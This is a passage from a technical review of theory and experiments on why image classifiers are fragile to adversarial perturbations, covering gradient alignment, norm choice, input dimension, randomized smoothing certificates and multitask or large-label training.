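For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues first analyse a small neighbourhood of one input. Theorem 7 concerns two small steps from the input, each towards the nearest point of a different class. To give one of the resulting points the same two scores as the other, an attacker needs to add only the part of the difference between the points that lies in the plane spanned by the two scores' gradients. If the gradients and the difference were independent random vectors, this part would average 2/N of the difference's squared length. Such independence is as doubtful for a trained network as it was in the 2019 linear theorem. The theorem is also limited to pairs of scores near one input and does not show that the label changes there.

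A second argument covers the whole distance between classes. Let x₂ be an example of class 2, x₁ the nearest example of class 1, L the distance between them, and g the score for class 2 minus the score for class 1. Alignment is cos θ, the cosine of the angle between the gradient of g and the line from x₂ to x₁. Gao and colleagues write the change in g, called D, in two ways:

- Along the straight line, D is the sum of ‖∇g‖ · cos θ over the length L.
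- Along an attack that always follows the steepest descent, D is the sum of −‖∇g‖ over the attack's length z.

If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the two sums can be equal only if z is about L times the magnitude of the average alignment. An alignment of 0.1 would let an attacker produce the same change in g over a tenth of the distance. With perfect alignment, the attack would be no shorter than moving straight to the other class.

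If g is linear and the boundary crosses the line halfway, then by trigonometry the boundary's distance from x₂ is exactly (L/2)·|cos θ|. So if alignment predicts attack size in a trained network, that is evidence that the network is nearly linear over that distance. It doesn't explain why the alignment is poor, which may have a cause other than reducing the number of dimensions.

Uneven gradients can also cause fragility without any misalignment. Suppose g changes only along the line from x₂ to x₁, so the alignment is perfect, but falls so steeply near x₂ that the boundary is only a tenth of the way to x₁. An attack on x₂ then needs only 20% of the length it would need against the minimum-distance rule. Gao and colleagues limit their claim that misalignment is necessary for fragility to cases where gradient lengths do not change dramatically.

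### Small experiments on artificial data

To test Theorem 6, Gao and colleagues trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden neurons on all 4,096 points in a 12-dimensional version of the data. Of 50 runs, 20 reached perfect training accuracy. In 18 of those, the weight vector pointed within about 26 degrees of the direction that exact outputs require. The average size of the alignment in these 18 runs was 0.3645 (the predicted value was 0.3280), so the networks had a little over a third of the best possible tolerance.

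The agreement is close, but the 18 runs include only those in which the theorem's assumption about the weights roughly held, which favours agreement. In a separate list of ten perfectly accurate runs, one network had learned a quite different direction, with an alignment of 0.78 against a predicted 0.07. An accurate network can evidently violate the theorem's condition in 12 dimensions, even if it usually doesn't. The predicted value would average about 0.24 over all random matrices of this size, so the higher figure among the successful runs suggests that training succeeded more often where the classes were easier to separate.

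Gao and colleagues also multiplied every column of A except the last by 5, which leaves the theorem's prediction unchanged. The scaling makes the benchmark valid in 12 dimensions, because without it the closest point of the opposite class would often not be the one that differs only in its last sign. But it also means that a linear network has to be five times less sensitive to the other columns to get every sign right, which pushes its weights towards the exact solution that the theorem assumes.

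ReLU networks gave similar results. Across 50 accurate networks with one hidden layer, again in 12 dimensions, the average ratio of local tolerance to the best possible was about 0.33 at each of ten points between two opposing examples. In 17 dimensions, gradient-based attacks on ten inputs from each class needed perturbations averaging 15.5% and 14.6% of the best possible tolerance for the two classes. These closely matched the alignments, which were 0.153 and 0.150. The results are weaker evidence of how robustness falls with dimension, because the linear experiments covered only 7 to 17 dimensions, over which √N rises from 2.6 to 4.1.

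### Five digits and four dogs

On real images, nobody knows the nearest valid example of another class. For MNIST, Gao and colleagues made one by blanking out part of the upper-left stroke of a 7 until a convolutional network called the result a 1. They took half the distance between the two images as the best possible tolerance, then measured how large an attack had to be to make the network read the original as a 1. They did this for five digits:

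| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the distance to the altered image | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.72 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| Attack, as a share of half the distance | 25% | 69% | 57% | 82% | 81% |
| Size of the alignment at the original image | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Path-based prediction of the attack's share | 28% | 61% | 56% | 35% | 80% |

The path-based prediction sums alignment times gradient length along the line between the images, then divides by the gradient length at the original image. It is close to the actual attack size for four of the five digits. The prediction from alignment alone is close only for Digit 1, and for the other four digits the attacks are two to three times larger than predicted.

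Four of the five attacks used perturbations larger than half the estimated best tolerance, so this network was only mildly fragile by the paper's standard. It may be more fragile than these results suggest, since the fast gradient sign method rarely finds the shortest ℓ2 perturbation. The benchmark is also weak because it relied on the network's output to determine when enough of the stroke was gone, and a person or a better classifier might have chosen a different point.

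The gap was much larger for Inception-ResNet-v2, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Gao and colleagues attacked four pictures of English springer spaniels to make the network see Afghan hounds, and used the nearest Afghan hound photograph to each as the benchmark:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, as a share of half the distance | 5.9% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
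| Size of the average alignment along the line | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 |
| Path-based prediction of the attack's share | 7.7% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 8.1% |

Three of these figures differ from those printed in the paper, which are inconsistent with its other numbers. The attack shares for Pictures 1 and 2 are calculated from the paper's attack lengths and distances, and replace the printed 7.2% and 8.3%. The alignment for Picture 2 is the average of the eleven values the paper lists, and replaces the printed 0.0348.

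Alignment alone would predict attacks well below 1% of half the distance. The path-based figures are the right size only because the gradients along the line are, on average, much longer than the gradient at the original photograph. The simple rule that attack size follows alignment assumes gradients of roughly equal length, so it fails for these pictures by a factor of ten or more. The predictions also do not track the differences between pictures, since the picture with the smallest prediction has the largest share.

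The attack lengths were almost identical, between 5.80 and 5.87, although the distances to the Afghan hounds ranged from 161 to 198. This suggests that the attack's step size, rather than the distance to the boundary, set the length. The benchmark is also probably too large, because the nearest Afghan hound in a collection of photographs may be much further away than the nearest image that a person would accept as one. Still, attacks of this size are tiny compared with any plausible change from one breed to the other, so the experiment is stronger evidence of severe fragility than of its cause.

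### Random weights

Other theorems prove fragility without prescribing the network's outputs. Daniely and Schacham studied random ReLU networks whose layers narrow rapidly. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) dropped this narrowing requirement. Vardi and colleagues studied networks produced by gradient training. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and n is the number of training points.

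| Theorem | Network | Data | Length of attack | Known to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Linear, exact one-hot outputs | N Gaussian points, one per class | Constant | √N |
| Gao and colleagues, Theorem 6 | Linear, outputs exactly ±1 | 2^N points, label set by one sign | Constant | √N |
| Daniely and Schacham | Random ReLU, each layer much narrower than the last | Any distribution | ‖x‖/√N | Depends on the data |
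| Bartlett and colleagues | Random ReLU, fixed depth | Any fixed non-zero input | ‖x‖/√N | Depends on the data |
| Vardi and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU after gradient training | n nearly perpendicular points of length √N | √(N/n) | √N |

The size ‖x‖/√N comes from a property of random linear functions. A random weight vector w is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so the output w·x is usually about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√N. Moving straight towards the boundary changes the output at a rate of ‖w‖, so the output reaches zero after a distance of about ‖x‖/√N. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network behaves almost linearly in a fairly large ball around the input. Within that ball, the gradient stays large and hardly changes, so the same calculation applies.

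Random networks of limited depth are fragile whether their layers widen, narrow or stay the same width, provided that the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. Their fragility therefore does not depend on squeezing the input through ever smaller layers. The limit on depth matters because, if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of N, the network computes an almost constant function, which has no nearby adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

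An attack of length ‖x‖/√N is small compared with the input, but it may not be small compared with the distance between classes. In Theorem 6, the inputs have length about N, so ‖x‖/√N is about √N, which is as much as the minimum-distance rule can tolerate. A theorem about random weights therefore cannot establish a loss of robustness without some assumption about the classes. Gao and colleagues point out that their constant-size attack is a stronger result for the data in Theorem 6.

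### What gradient training prefers

Vardi and colleagues deal with the objection that trained weights are not random. They analyse two-layer ReLU networks with a single output, trained in infinitely small steps on a standard loss. Earlier work had shown that once such a network labels all its training data correctly, its weights keep growing while their proportions approach a solution of a particular kind. That solution satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

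minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, and yᵢ is +1 or −1. In a linear classifier, keeping the weights small while fixing the scores moves the boundary as far as possible from the data, but in a two-layer network it can move the boundary closer to the data.

The simplest example has one training point on each of the N axes, at distance √N from the origin, with half the points in each class. The robust network with neurons max(0, 2⟨xⱼ, x⟩/N − 1) and a second network with neurons max(0, ⟨xⱼ, x⟩/N) both output the correct label, exactly +1 or −1, at every training point. The second network has smaller weights and no biases, so it achieves a lower value in the minimisation problem.

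It is also much more fragile. In the robust network, the biases keep all the other neurons switched off until the input has moved at least √N/2, which is 14 when N is 784. Without biases, the other 783 neurons are exactly at the point of switching on. A perturbation that moves the input slightly towards all 392 points of the opposite class activates 392 neurons together, and their small contributions add up. A perturbation of length 2.83 is enough to change the output from +1 to −1, whatever N is.

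The general theorem shows that every solution of this kind is fragile when the points are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. A single perturbation, a multiple of the sum of all the yᵢxᵢ, changes the classification of every training point, with its sign reversed for the opposite class. Its length is constant when n is proportional to N and the points are very close to perpendicular. For random points on a sphere, the proof covers only about √N of them, and the length is about N^(1/4). The result does not depend on the network's width or starting weights.

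This is consistent with the alignment account, in which the direction of attack combines all n training points, so its alignment with the line between any two opposing points is only about √(2/n), or 0.05 for 784 points. The misalignment comes from the preference for small weights. The robust network has the same layers, single output and values on the training data, so none of these makes fragility unavoidable.

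In experiments on random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the same attack worked with up to N^1.5 training points, far beyond the theorem's limit. It changed the label of every point with a score at or near the minimum, and at least 92% of the points had such scores. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so no network could have been accurate on new examples, and the theorem concerns only the training points.

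According to Gao and colleagues, Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro (2023) extended the result to mixtures of Gaussian clusters, whose centres still have to be nearly perpendicular. Because the data are clustered, a network can classify new examples accurately and still be fragile. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that two-layer networks are fragile when their training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

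## How the choice of norm and the input dimension change the result

The theorems about trained and random networks use ℓ2 distances, but perturbations to image classifiers' inputs are most often bounded in ℓ∞. Changing the norm changes both the attacker's best perturbation and the best robustness any classifier could have.

### The dual-norm rule

Take a linear score w·x, where w holds one weight for each of the N input numbers. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The largest possible change depends on how the budget ε limits δ:

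| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Points along w and has length ε | ε‖w‖₂ |
| ℓ∞ | Moves every number by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight | ε‖w‖₁ |
| ℓ1 | Spends the whole budget on the number with the largest weight | ε · max\|wᵢ\| |

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values, so an ℓ1 budget limits the total change over all pixels. In general, a perturbation within an ℓp budget of ε can change the score by up to ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

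If every weight has size a, then ‖w‖₂ is a√N and ‖w‖₁ is aN. For the same ε, the ℓ∞ attacker moves the score √N times as far as the ℓ2 attacker, or 28 times as far for an MNIST image. If only one weight is nonzero, both attackers move the score equally far.

The same ε, however, allows different amounts of change under different norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, and a perturbation that changes every number by that much has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for the same images is 128/255, or about 0.50, and *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, also uses it. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore move an image about three and a half times as far in Euclidean distance. If the ℓ2 budget were 1.74, the two attackers could change an equal-weight score by the same amount.

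### Which ℓ2 results carry over

A perturbation's ℓ∞ length, the largest change it makes to any pixel, is never greater than its ℓ2 length. A proof that a small ℓ2 perturbation succeeds therefore also proves that an equally small ℓ∞ perturbation succeeds. But fragility is measured relative to the distance between classes, which also depends on the norm.

The minimum-distance benchmark applies in any norm. The best tolerance an accurate classifier can guarantee is half the distance between the classes, measured in that norm.

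Yi and colleagues' proof for random linear compression works only for ℓ2, but its conclusion still holds for ℓ∞. In the example with 784 pixels, ten random sums and centres 20 apart in ℓ2, an attacker can make the compressed numbers match by changing each pixel by about 0.10, although the centres differ by at least 20/28, or about 0.71, in some pixel. Gao and colleagues' Theorem 1 also has an ℓ∞ counterpart. Changing every coordinate by about 0.045 typically brings a score from 1 to 0, while any two of the random training points almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some coordinate.

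The ℓ1 norm can give the opposite result. Suppose two images differ in only ten of their 784 pixels and the compression keeps 100 random sums of the pixels. An ℓ2 attacker can match the target's sums with a perturbation about 36% as long as the real difference. But with high probability, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that matches them is the real difference, so an ℓ1 attacker gains nothing from the compression. Engineers use the same fact in compressed sensing to reconstruct signals with few non-zero values from a small number of random measurements.

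### The linearity argument

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used the ℓ∞ case of the dual-norm rule to explain fragility. An 8-bit image discards brightness differences below 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should ignore a perturbation that changes every pixel by less than that. But if a linear classifier's weights have an average size of m, changing each of N pixels by ε can change the score by εmN. Since ε does not shrink as N grows, many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the score.

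Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers deliberately keep neural networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. As evidence, they point to the success of the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for a linear score but only approximate for a network. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits it was shown.

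The attack's effect on the score grows with N, but the clean score can grow just as fast, so a large N does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Suppose two classes differ by 2a in every pixel and all the weights equal m. A typical image then has a score amN away from the boundary, and the attack moves it by εmN, so the attack succeeds only if ε exceeds a, however many pixels there are. A classifier is at risk when it spreads weight over many pixels in which the classes hardly differ.

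The argument also does not show that fragility is inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that stays constant around each training point, which a linear classifier cannot do. This does not guarantee that training will find such a function.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that its results refute the linear explanation of adversarial examples. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and the paper computes exactly where a straight line through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. Images and their adversarial versions lay in different pieces, and lines in the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than lines in random directions. These results do refute the idea that both images lie in one linear piece, but the number of crossings doesn't show how much the slope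 changes at each one. A score can bend slightly hundreds of times and still follow its initial slope closely enough for a one-step attack to work.

### Gradients and input dimension

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the predicted rate of growth. Networks usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron, which keeps signal strength steady across layers. A typical weight on N inputs then has a magnitude of about 1/√N, so εmN grows only as √N.

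They proved this for ReLU networks of any depth, including convolutional ones. The proof assumes that:

- weights average zero and have a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, regardless of the weights.

The conditions on the weights hold by design before training starts, and the condition on the ReLUs holds approximately.

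Under these assumptions, the ℓ2 length of each score's gradient does not depend on N, so to first order a fixed ℓ2 budget does the same damage to large and small images. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √N, and so does the damage from a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state that vulnerability grows as √N for every ℓp norm, but they let the budget grow as N^(1/p) to keep the typical change per pixel constant, and this larger budget accounts for all the growth in the ℓ2 case.

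Although training breaks the assumptions about the weights, the √N growth persisted when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on enlarged images. Strong adversarial training removed this dependence on dimension with little loss of accuracy, but further adversarial training reduced accuracy quickly. Gradients also stayed much larger on test images than on training images, so the protection generalised poorly.

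The theorem concerns the loss, and a large rise in the loss need not change a label. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes their gradients ten times as large without changing any label. In experiments with trained networks on CIFAR-10, however, the share of images whose labels an attack could change closely followed the average size of the gradient, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient also rose and fell together, so training against one kind of attack protected against the other.

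### Robustness in one norm at the expense of another

Training a classifier against attacks in one norm does not always protect it against attacks in another. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) cites tests by Schott and colleagues of the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks and to 0% under ℓ0 attacks. Schott and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that ℓ∞ training should produce this result, because the best boundary for ℓ∞ is not the best one for ℓ2.

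Their proof uses two classes that lie on concentric spheres. In the ℓ2 norm, the points equally far from both classes form a sphere midway between them. In the ℓ∞ norm, the points within a given distance of a centre form an N-dimensional cube, whose corners are √N times as far from the centre as its faces are, measured in ℓ2. If such a cube rests on top of the inner sphere and is enlarged until its upper corners touch the outer sphere, its centre is equally far from both spheres in ℓ∞ but very close to the inner one in ℓ2. With radii of 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the centre is only 0.098 above the inner sphere, whereas the midway sphere is 1 above it. This height shrinks as 1/√N.

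Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. Their example of two spheres does not quite establish this, because the proof examines only the boundary equidistant from them in ℓ∞. Along a diagonal, the spheres are 2/28, or 0.071, apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so no boundary can guarantee a tolerance above 0.036. The sphere midway between them reaches this limit and is also the best boundary for ℓ2.

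A simpler example does show a conflict for every classifier. Suppose images A and B belong to different classes and differ by 1 in one pixel and by 0.1 in each of the other 783. The largest tolerance a classifier can have on both images is 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 1.49 in ℓ2. Replacing A's values in the 783 pixels with B's and moving the remaining pixel 0.49 of the way towards B gives an image that is 0.49 from A in ℓ∞ but only 0.51 from B in ℓ2. A classifier that keeps A's label under all ℓ∞ changes up to 0.49 must give this image the same label, so an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.51 is enough to fool it on B.

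### Directions that lead off the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the number of pixels matters less for robustness than codimension. They model each class as a manifold, a smooth k-dimensional surface in the N-dimensional input space. Its codimension is N − k, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. A classifier can label every point on the surface correctly and still mislabel points just off it.

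Adversarial training protects a ball around each training point, and in high codimension these balls fill very little of the region that needs protection. For example, the training points might lie on a flat two-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions, on a grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the surface. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the balls then fill at most 0.4% of the region within one radius of the surface. Correct labels inside the balls guarantee correctness only in that small fraction of the region, though a network may also classify points outside them correctly.

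To test this, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two parallel planes 2 units apart, using ℓ2 adversarial training with a budget of 1. They still found adversarial examples well within the budget, and smaller perturbations were enough as codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, was perfectly robust with only 450. High codimension therefore does not make fragility inevitable. Their guarantee for nearest neighbours holds in every ℓp norm, provided the training points lie densely enough on the surface, but their calculation of the balls' volume applies only to ℓ2.

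### Changing only a few pixels

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) give an argument for the ℓ0 norm that is close to the feature compression hypothesis in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. They claim that an attacker needs to change only about M pixels to control a network's M scores, however large the input dimension N is.

Their method starts with an image x and any image y from the target class. Along the straight line from x to y, the network's scores trace a path made of straight segments. The attacker picks M pixels and keeps the rest fixed. Within each linear piece of the network, changing M pixels is normally enough to move the M scores in any direction, so the attacker can follow the path until the scores equal those of y. The attacker sometimes gets stuck where two pieces meet, but one extra pixel is enough to get past. The attack may take thousands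 of steps, but in ℓ0 a pixel counts once however often it changes. Shamir and colleagues say their argument fails in ℓ2 because the steps would add up.

In an experiment on a small MNIST network with ten output scores, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways made the network classify an image of a 7 as each of the other digits. No solution was found with 10 pixels.

The argument lets pixels take any value, including values far darker than black or brighter than white. In the linear example, matching ten random sums by changing ten pixels means solving ten equations with ten unknowns, but the solution typically has an ℓ2 length of about 90, or nearly 30 per pixel, when black and white are only 1 apart. The best ℓ2 perturbation has a length of 2.26. Shamir and colleagues suggest that adversarial training cannot remove few-pixel attacks, but their reasoning does not establish this for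 valid images. They cite better evidence that such attacks are practical, an experiment by Su and colleagues in which altering one pixel changed a network's prediction for most CIFAR-10 test images.

### Limits on ℓ∞ certificates

Randomized smoothing is a way of proving that no perturbation within a budget can change a label. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a theorem by Cohen and colleagues (2019) guarantees that the answer stays the same for all ℓ2 perturbations shorter than

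(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 99% and p₂ is 1%, the guaranteed radius is 1.16 for an image of any size.

Dividing this ℓ2 radius by √N gives an ℓ∞ guarantee, which shrinks as the image gets larger. The guarantee is 0.021, or about 5/255, for a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.0026, less than one brightness step, for a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels. Certifying the usual 8/255 for the larger image would require noise with a standard deviation of about 6, which would obscure an image whose values run from 0 to 1.

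Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of input values, for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. They considered a classifier that uses only the sum of the input values. Noise with standard deviation σ spreads this sum by about σ√N, but raising every value by ε shifts it by εN, so an ε of about σ/√N can change the most common label. The certificate must hold for every classifier with the same label probabilities, including this one, so the certified radius cannot be larger.

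Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independent noise. Any noise that certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every classifier needs a variance that grows in proportion to N in at least 99% of the pixels. The same kind of limit applies to every ℓp norm with p above 2, while for p up to 2, constant noise per pixel can be enough.

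These theorems limit what one can prove from label probabilities alone, and the smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate shows. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) notes that more information about the underlying classifier could give better guarantees. Li and colleagues (2022) later obtained such information by sampling from a second noise distribution, and *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits them with being the first to overcome the dimension limit for ℓ∞ in theory. The certificate in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses a bound on how fast the underlying classifier's output can change.

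### Robustness to several norms at once

Recent tests confirm that ℓ∞ results overstate robustness to other attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Robust accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under ℓ∞ alone, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks. The dual-norm rule may explain this. In a linear classifier, resisting ℓ∞ attacks means keeping ‖w‖₁ small, which favours large weights on a few pixels, and an ℓ1 attacker need only change the pixel with the largest weight.

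Training against several norms together helps, at some expense. *S2O* adds a penalty on correlations between weights to an earlier multi-norm method and compares the result with other methods, including one by Croce and colleagues (2022). On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Method | Budgets (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2O | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
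| S2O | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |
| Croce and colleagues | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |

The last column counts only images that survive all three attacks. It nearly equals the lowest single-norm figure in each row, so images that withstand the most damaging attack almost always withstand the other two. At the larger budgets, S2O gains 12 points over Croce and colleagues' method on all three norms together but loses 8.6 points of clean accuracy.

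Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, tried to avoid this compromise by using different parts of a network for different norms. They started from one model trained against ℓ1 attacks and another trained against ℓ∞ attacks, then found a path of intermediate weights along which the models stayed reasonably robust. Models near each end were best against the norm used to train that end, and ℓ2 robustness peaked in between. Their combined network keeps several models from this path and selects among them for each input. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under all three attacks together was only 2.37 percentage points above that of the strongest earlier method they tested. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, the gain was 2.13 points.

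## Whether a small number of dimensions is itself the cause

Suppose two classes have one valid example each, at μ and −μ in 784 dimensions, with ‖μ‖ = 10. The examples are 20 apart, so no accurate classifier can tolerate perturbations longer than 10 on both. A classifier reaches that limit if it keeps only the input's component along μ and uses its sign to choose the label. If it keeps the component along a random direction instead, the two examples typically land only 0.36 either side of zero, and a perturbation of that length changes the label. Both classifiers reduce 784 numbers to one, but they differ in alignment, the cosine that Gao and colleagues measured in trained networks. Alignment is 1 for the component along μ and typically 1/28 for a random direction.

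Keeping more numbers is no guarantee either. With the best decision rule for each set of numbers, the tolerances are:

| What the classifier keeps | Numbers kept | Perturbation tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| The component along μ | 1 | 10 |
| The component along a random direction | 1 | about 0.36 |
| Random sums of the pixels | 10 | about 1.13 |
| Random sums of the pixels | 196 | about 5 |
| Everything except the component along a direction 2° from μ | 783 | 0.35 |

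The classifier in the last row discards one number out of 784 and is as fragile as one that discards 783 at random.

The same holds for more than two classes. If each class has one valid example, the rule that picks the nearest example depends only on the input's components along the lines joining the examples. For ten digits these lines span nine dimensions, so nine well-chosen numbers are enough for the best possible ℓ2 robustness. When a class has many valid examples, a few weighted sums may not be enough, as the data with the hidden sign showed, but a nonlinear summary can still be. For example, the minimum-distance rule for telling 7s from 1s depends only on the sign of a single number, the distance to the nearest valid 7 minus the distance to the nearest valid 1.

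Every classifier outputs a label, and a label for ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, whether the classifier is robust or fragile. The formula f(x) = g(h(x)), where h produces only a few numbers, therefore describes both kinds of classifier and cannot explain why one is more robust than the other.

Accuracy limits misalignment to some extent. If each class is a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel, scoring inputs along a typical random direction gives only 64% clean accuracy. An accuracy of 99% requires an alignment of at least 0.23, which raises the tolerance at the class centres to at least 2.3. A score can be both accurate and badly aligned only if the inputs within each class vary little in the direction it measures.

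### More tasks for the same network

If a small output caused fragility, enlarging the output should reduce it. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested this on networks that perform several tasks on the same image, such as naming the object at each pixel (segmentation) and estimating depth. The tasks share most layers but have separate output layers.

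Their theory uses the gradient of the average loss over M tasks. To first order, an ℓ2 attacker can raise that average by the budget times the gradient's length. If the M gradients have similar lengths and unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the length of their average falls as 1/√M. If every pair of gradients has correlation ρ, the length is proportional to

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

which never falls below √ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, even an unlimited number of tasks can only halve the damage.

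This theorem applies to an attacker who wants to damage all the tasks together. It does not imply that any single task is safer, because adding tasks to the average does not change the gradient of each task's own loss. Ten class scores do not act as ten tasks, because an attacker who wants a 7 read as a 1 needs only the score for 1 to overtake the score for 7.

Mao and colleagues trained a network for each of the 110 pairings of a main task with an extra task on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes. They attacked only the main task, using 50 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The extra task made the main one more robust in 90 of the 110 cases, with an average relative improvement of 10.23%. On street scenes, the attack cut a segmentation score from 48.6 to 10.2, and the extra tasks recovered only about 1.2 points.

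*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, a 2022 reply by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, found that the benefit of extra tasks depends on the setting. They trained 935 networks on combinations of the same 11 tasks. They confirmed the benefit for ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 8/255, but extra tasks did not reliably help against ℓ∞ attacks with the same nominal budget, or with any budget above 4/255. On a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move 443 times as far in Euclidean distance as an ℓ2 attacker with that budget, so the ℓ2 result concerns tiny perturbations, for which a first-order theory works best. In the larger networks, 80% of the multi-task versions were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

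The choice of added tasks seems to affect a network's robustness more than their number. Under attack, a segmentation network's error rose by 82% when segmentation was its only task, and by 86% to 97% when it had a second one. For detecting the edges where one object hides another, all four second tasks tested reduced the damage. Ghamizi and colleagues proved a bound on the extra vulnerability from adding a task. When tasks are weighted equally, the bound depends on the sensitivity of the new task and of the most sensitive existing task, but not on the number of tasks. Unequal weights appeared to help a great deal against projected gradient descent, but the benefit disappeared under two attacks that adapt as they run.

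Later work has added extra tasks to adversarial training instead of replacing it with them. *GAT* (2023) does this with carefully chosen tasks and reports 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than eight other adversarial training methods.

### Labels with thousands of numbers

The output can also be made larger without adding a task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, trained networks to output a spectrogram (a picture of sound) of the class name spoken aloud. For CIFAR images, the spectrogram has 4,096 values (64 × 64), more than the 3,072 in the image itself. The predicted class is the one whose spectrogram is closest to the output. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 92.7% in the deepest of three networks compared with 93.2% for ordinary labels, and accuracy under attack was consistently higher.

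Control experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions is not the cause. In one, each class's label was as large as a spectrogram but repeated a single value throughout. Networks trained on these labels were less robust than those trained on any other large label. In another, the labels were short vectors of random numbers, and the networks were about as robust as those trained on large, varied labels. Chen and colleagues conclude that labels help when they are both large and varied, but variety alone was enough for robustness, though not for learning from little data.

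A large output also doesn't mean that a network avoids compression. The part that produces the spectrogram expands it from only 64 numbers, and the ten target spectrograms differ in at most nine independent directions. The robustness figures are also provisional, because Chen and colleagues attacked the networks only with the fast gradient sign method and a five-step version of it.

### Error-correcting codes

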